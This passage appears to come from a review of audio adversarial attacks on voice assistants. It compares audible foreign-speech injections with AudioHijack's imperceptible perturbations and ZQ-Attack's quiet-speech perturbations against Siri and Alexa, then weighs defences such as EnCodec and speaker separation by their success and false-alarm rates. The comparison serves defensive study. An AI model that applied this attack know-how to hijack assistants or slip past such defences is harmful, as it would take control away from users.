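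The ten successes in 12 at up to 5 metres came from audible foreign speech, while AudioHijack's 79% to 96% came from imperceptible sounds in files that no loudspeaker played. Averaging the results would hide this difference, and neither shows that imperceptible sounds can control an assistant from across a room. ZQ-Attack falls between the two types because its perturbation starts as quiet speech, which may be part of why it worked on Siri and Alexa.

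Defences differ in the same way. EnCodec blocked the recorded noise from the laptop, but it is designed to keep speech intelligible, so it would probably let a spoken command through. Liu and colleagues separate the voices in a recording and check whether a second speaker is giving instructions. This reduced the success rate of foreign speech from 72% to 29%, but it also flagged 35% of harmless requests when there was background noise from a meeting.
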